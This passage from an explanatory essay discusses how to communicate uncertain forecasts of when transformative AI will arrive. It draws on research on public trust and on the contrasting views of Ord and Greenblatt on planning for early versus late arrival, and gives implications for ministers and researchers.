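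These results suggest that "likely (60–70%)" would communicate a forecast better than "likely" with a definition in a footnote. They also bear on one critic's argument about *AI 2027* that most people can only treat a 10% chance of disaster as impossible or certain, so publicising it makes them expect the disaster and then dismiss later warnings when it doesn't come. The people in these experiments instead moved extreme probabilities towards the middle. But they were only interpreting sentences, and people might still act as the critic fears when they have to decide what to do.

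A forecaster may also worry that admitting so much uncertainty will make people stop listening. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and some were told in words that the true figure could be higher or lower.

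People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish an 80% interval, but it is weaker evidence about AI forecasts because the experiments concerned measured facts about the present. An interval from next year to after 2050 might reduce trust much more, and neither group of researchers tested how people understand a distribution over dates.

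### Which part of the forecast to emphasise

Two people can accurately report the same distribution and leave opposite impressions if one says that AI could transform the world within a few years and the other says that it is more likely to take ten or twenty. Ord points out that both are true on his own forecast. People who are worried or excited about AI tend to make the first statement because an early arrival would matter so much. More cautious people make the second because they consider only what is most probable.

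Ord's main worry about naming an early year is that the year will pass uneventfully. If 2027 does, he expects some people to dismiss *AI 2027*, and perhaps everyone who warns about AI, because so many media outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction. He thinks a single year is just as bad for planning. Someone who planned only for the most likely presidential term in Kokotajlo's January forecast would be unprepared for an early arrival and would miss the opportunities of a late one.

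Greenblatt agrees with Ord that the distribution is wide, but argues that most people should still focus on preparing for AI to arrive early. Early in 2026, he gave the full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thinks this preparation does more good if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, the danger is greater, and it is easier to prepare for a world that still resembles today's. He expects work aimed at an early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI comes early.

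A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives before a long project is finished, which makes the project worthless. If AI arrives later, the project is worth *m*. Work aimed at an early arrival is worth *L* if AI comes early and *t* if it comes late. The long project is then the better choice if:

*m* > *t* + *L* · *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *L* = 2 and *t* = 0.5. Work aimed at AI arriving early then keeps a quarter of its value if AI arrives late.

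| Chance of early arrival | The long project is better if *m* is above |
|---|---|
| 20% (Ord, within five years) | 1.0 |
| 50% (Greenblatt, within five years) | 2.5 |
| 65% (invented) | 4.2 |

With these values, a five-year project worth 2 would be a good choice on Ord's probabilities and a bad one on Greenblatt's. If it were worth 3, it would be a good choice on both. Ord thinks that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that in about half of cases, someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it, even after allowing for AI. Their probabilities also differ partly because Greenblatt is forecasting the automation of AI research, which would probably come before the transformative AI in Ord's forecast.

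**For a minister**, the two views have much the same implications. Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival, and Greenblatt's reasons for working on early scenarios apply to them too. Ord warns ministers against two mistakes. One is to choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts consider that credible too. The other is to wait for the date to become clearer, which may not happen until the AI is almost here.

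A minister also has enough staff and money to prepare for more than one date. Work on the safeguards needed for an early arrival has to start now, but laws and institutions should still work in 2037, even if today's leading companies are gone. The most useful question to ask a forecaster is how likely the AI is to arrive before the next election and before the one after that.

**For a researcher**, the disagreement matters much more, because one person can't divide five years of work among projects suited to every possible date. Greenblatt's view favours projects that produce something useful within a year or two. Ord's leaves room for a doctorate, a book or a new field of research, especially for people unusually well suited to one. Greenblatt makes a partial exception for work on making the future go as well as possible, rather than on preventing a disaster. He has some sympathy for the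 argument that such work may do more good if AI arrives late.

The right choice for a researcher also depends on what other researchers are doing. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk already put too much effort into scenarios where AI arrives early, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know what the whole field is working on. One reader disagreed and said that research on problems other than alignment almost never considers how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. A survey of the arrival dates that current projects assume would help settle this, and it would be much easier than making a better forecast.
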